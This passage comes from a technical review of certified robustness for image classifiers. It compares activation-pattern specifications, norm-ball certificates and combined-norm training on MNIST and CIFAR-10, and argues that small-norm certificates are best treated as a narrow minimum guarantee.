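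They also combined the patterns with L∞ balls. For seven digits with known adversarial examples within 0.05, they proved that every image in the ball that followed the pattern got the right label. For six of the seven, this held even at 0.3. The adversarial examples still fool the network, but the proofs don't cover them because they don't follow the pattern. A system would benefit from these proofs only if it rejected every input that follows no pattern, including about 22% of ordinary test digits. On CIFAR-10, they combined patterns and balls in proofs for three of seven photographs at a radius of 0.12, and each proof ruled out only one wrong class.

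Checking whether an input follows a pattern takes a single run of the network, but knowing what the pattern means is harder. If a network ignores faint strokes, a three and an eight made by adding faint strokes to it could follow the same pattern, and the proof would guarantee the same label for both. Images that people would not recognise as any digit can also follow a pattern.

### Richer specifications, open-ended testing or a narrow minimum

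*Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024), a follow-up on activation patterns, argues that researchers have concentrated on verifying larger networks and largely overlooked what to verify. Cullen and colleagues made a similar case in 2025, pointing out that an attacker can get around a certificate in one norm by switching to another. They want researchers to maximise the range of attacks that certificates cover, including threat models without an Lp norm, such as a limit on the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions in a sequence. They accept that a defender might have to compute several certificates for each input, and that the field would need new ways to compare results. The 2026 work on mixed inputs moves towards this goal, but the CIFAR-10 results for combined norms show how much accuracy can fall when certificates cover more attacks.

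An attacker can look for a change that a specification omits, however many it lists. This is the main argument for testing against attacks the defender did not plan for. Alotaibi and Ahmed's 2026 catalogue of diffusion attacks and the 2025 human-rating framework *SCOOTER* provide much of what such tests need, though neither is a case against certificates.

Wong and Kolter's corruption experiment shows why such tests are useful even for a certified classifier. They kept three corruptions out of training, one each from the weather, blur and digital groups. On these, a network with ordinary training was 68.1% accurate and a smoothed classifier with a low noise level was 84.2% accurate. The smoothed classifier with the highest noise level had the best certified accuracy at 3.9, but it was only 65.0% accurate on the three corruptions. Nobody could have worked out these accuracies from the certificates.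 The test was still mild, because the three corruptions were related to those in training and nobody searched for the worst version of each.

Other researchers still treat the norm ball as the basic guarantee. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a review from July 2026, defines certified robustness in terms of a norm ball and calls it "a cornerstone of trustworthy deep learning". Jiang and colleagues call Lp robustness "the bedrock" of robustness to other changes. They tested this on CIFAR-10 by certifying their networks against small geometric and lighting changes not used in training. Averaged over three sets of changes, certified accuracy was 28.1% after L∞ training, 12.2% after L2 training and up to 34.9% after combined training. Combined training also raised certified accuracy against patches of 2 by 2 pixels from 0% to 16%.

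These gains are modest and do not justify the word "bedrock". The L2-trained network was certified for none of the photographs in two of the three sets. For rotations of up to 10°, combined training reached at most 35.1%, while Li and colleagues certified 70.6% with a method designed for rotation, though they used a different kind of proof. Jiang and colleagues also found that a network trained for geometric changes lacked robustness in the Lp norms, so neither kind of training replaces the other.

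The case for small-norm certificates as a narrow minimum does not depend on whether they help with other changes. Given two images, anyone can subtract one from the other and calculate whether the second lies inside the certified ball around the first. Checking whether it lies in a learned set requires searching for a z that reproduces it, and a failed search does not prove that no such z exists.
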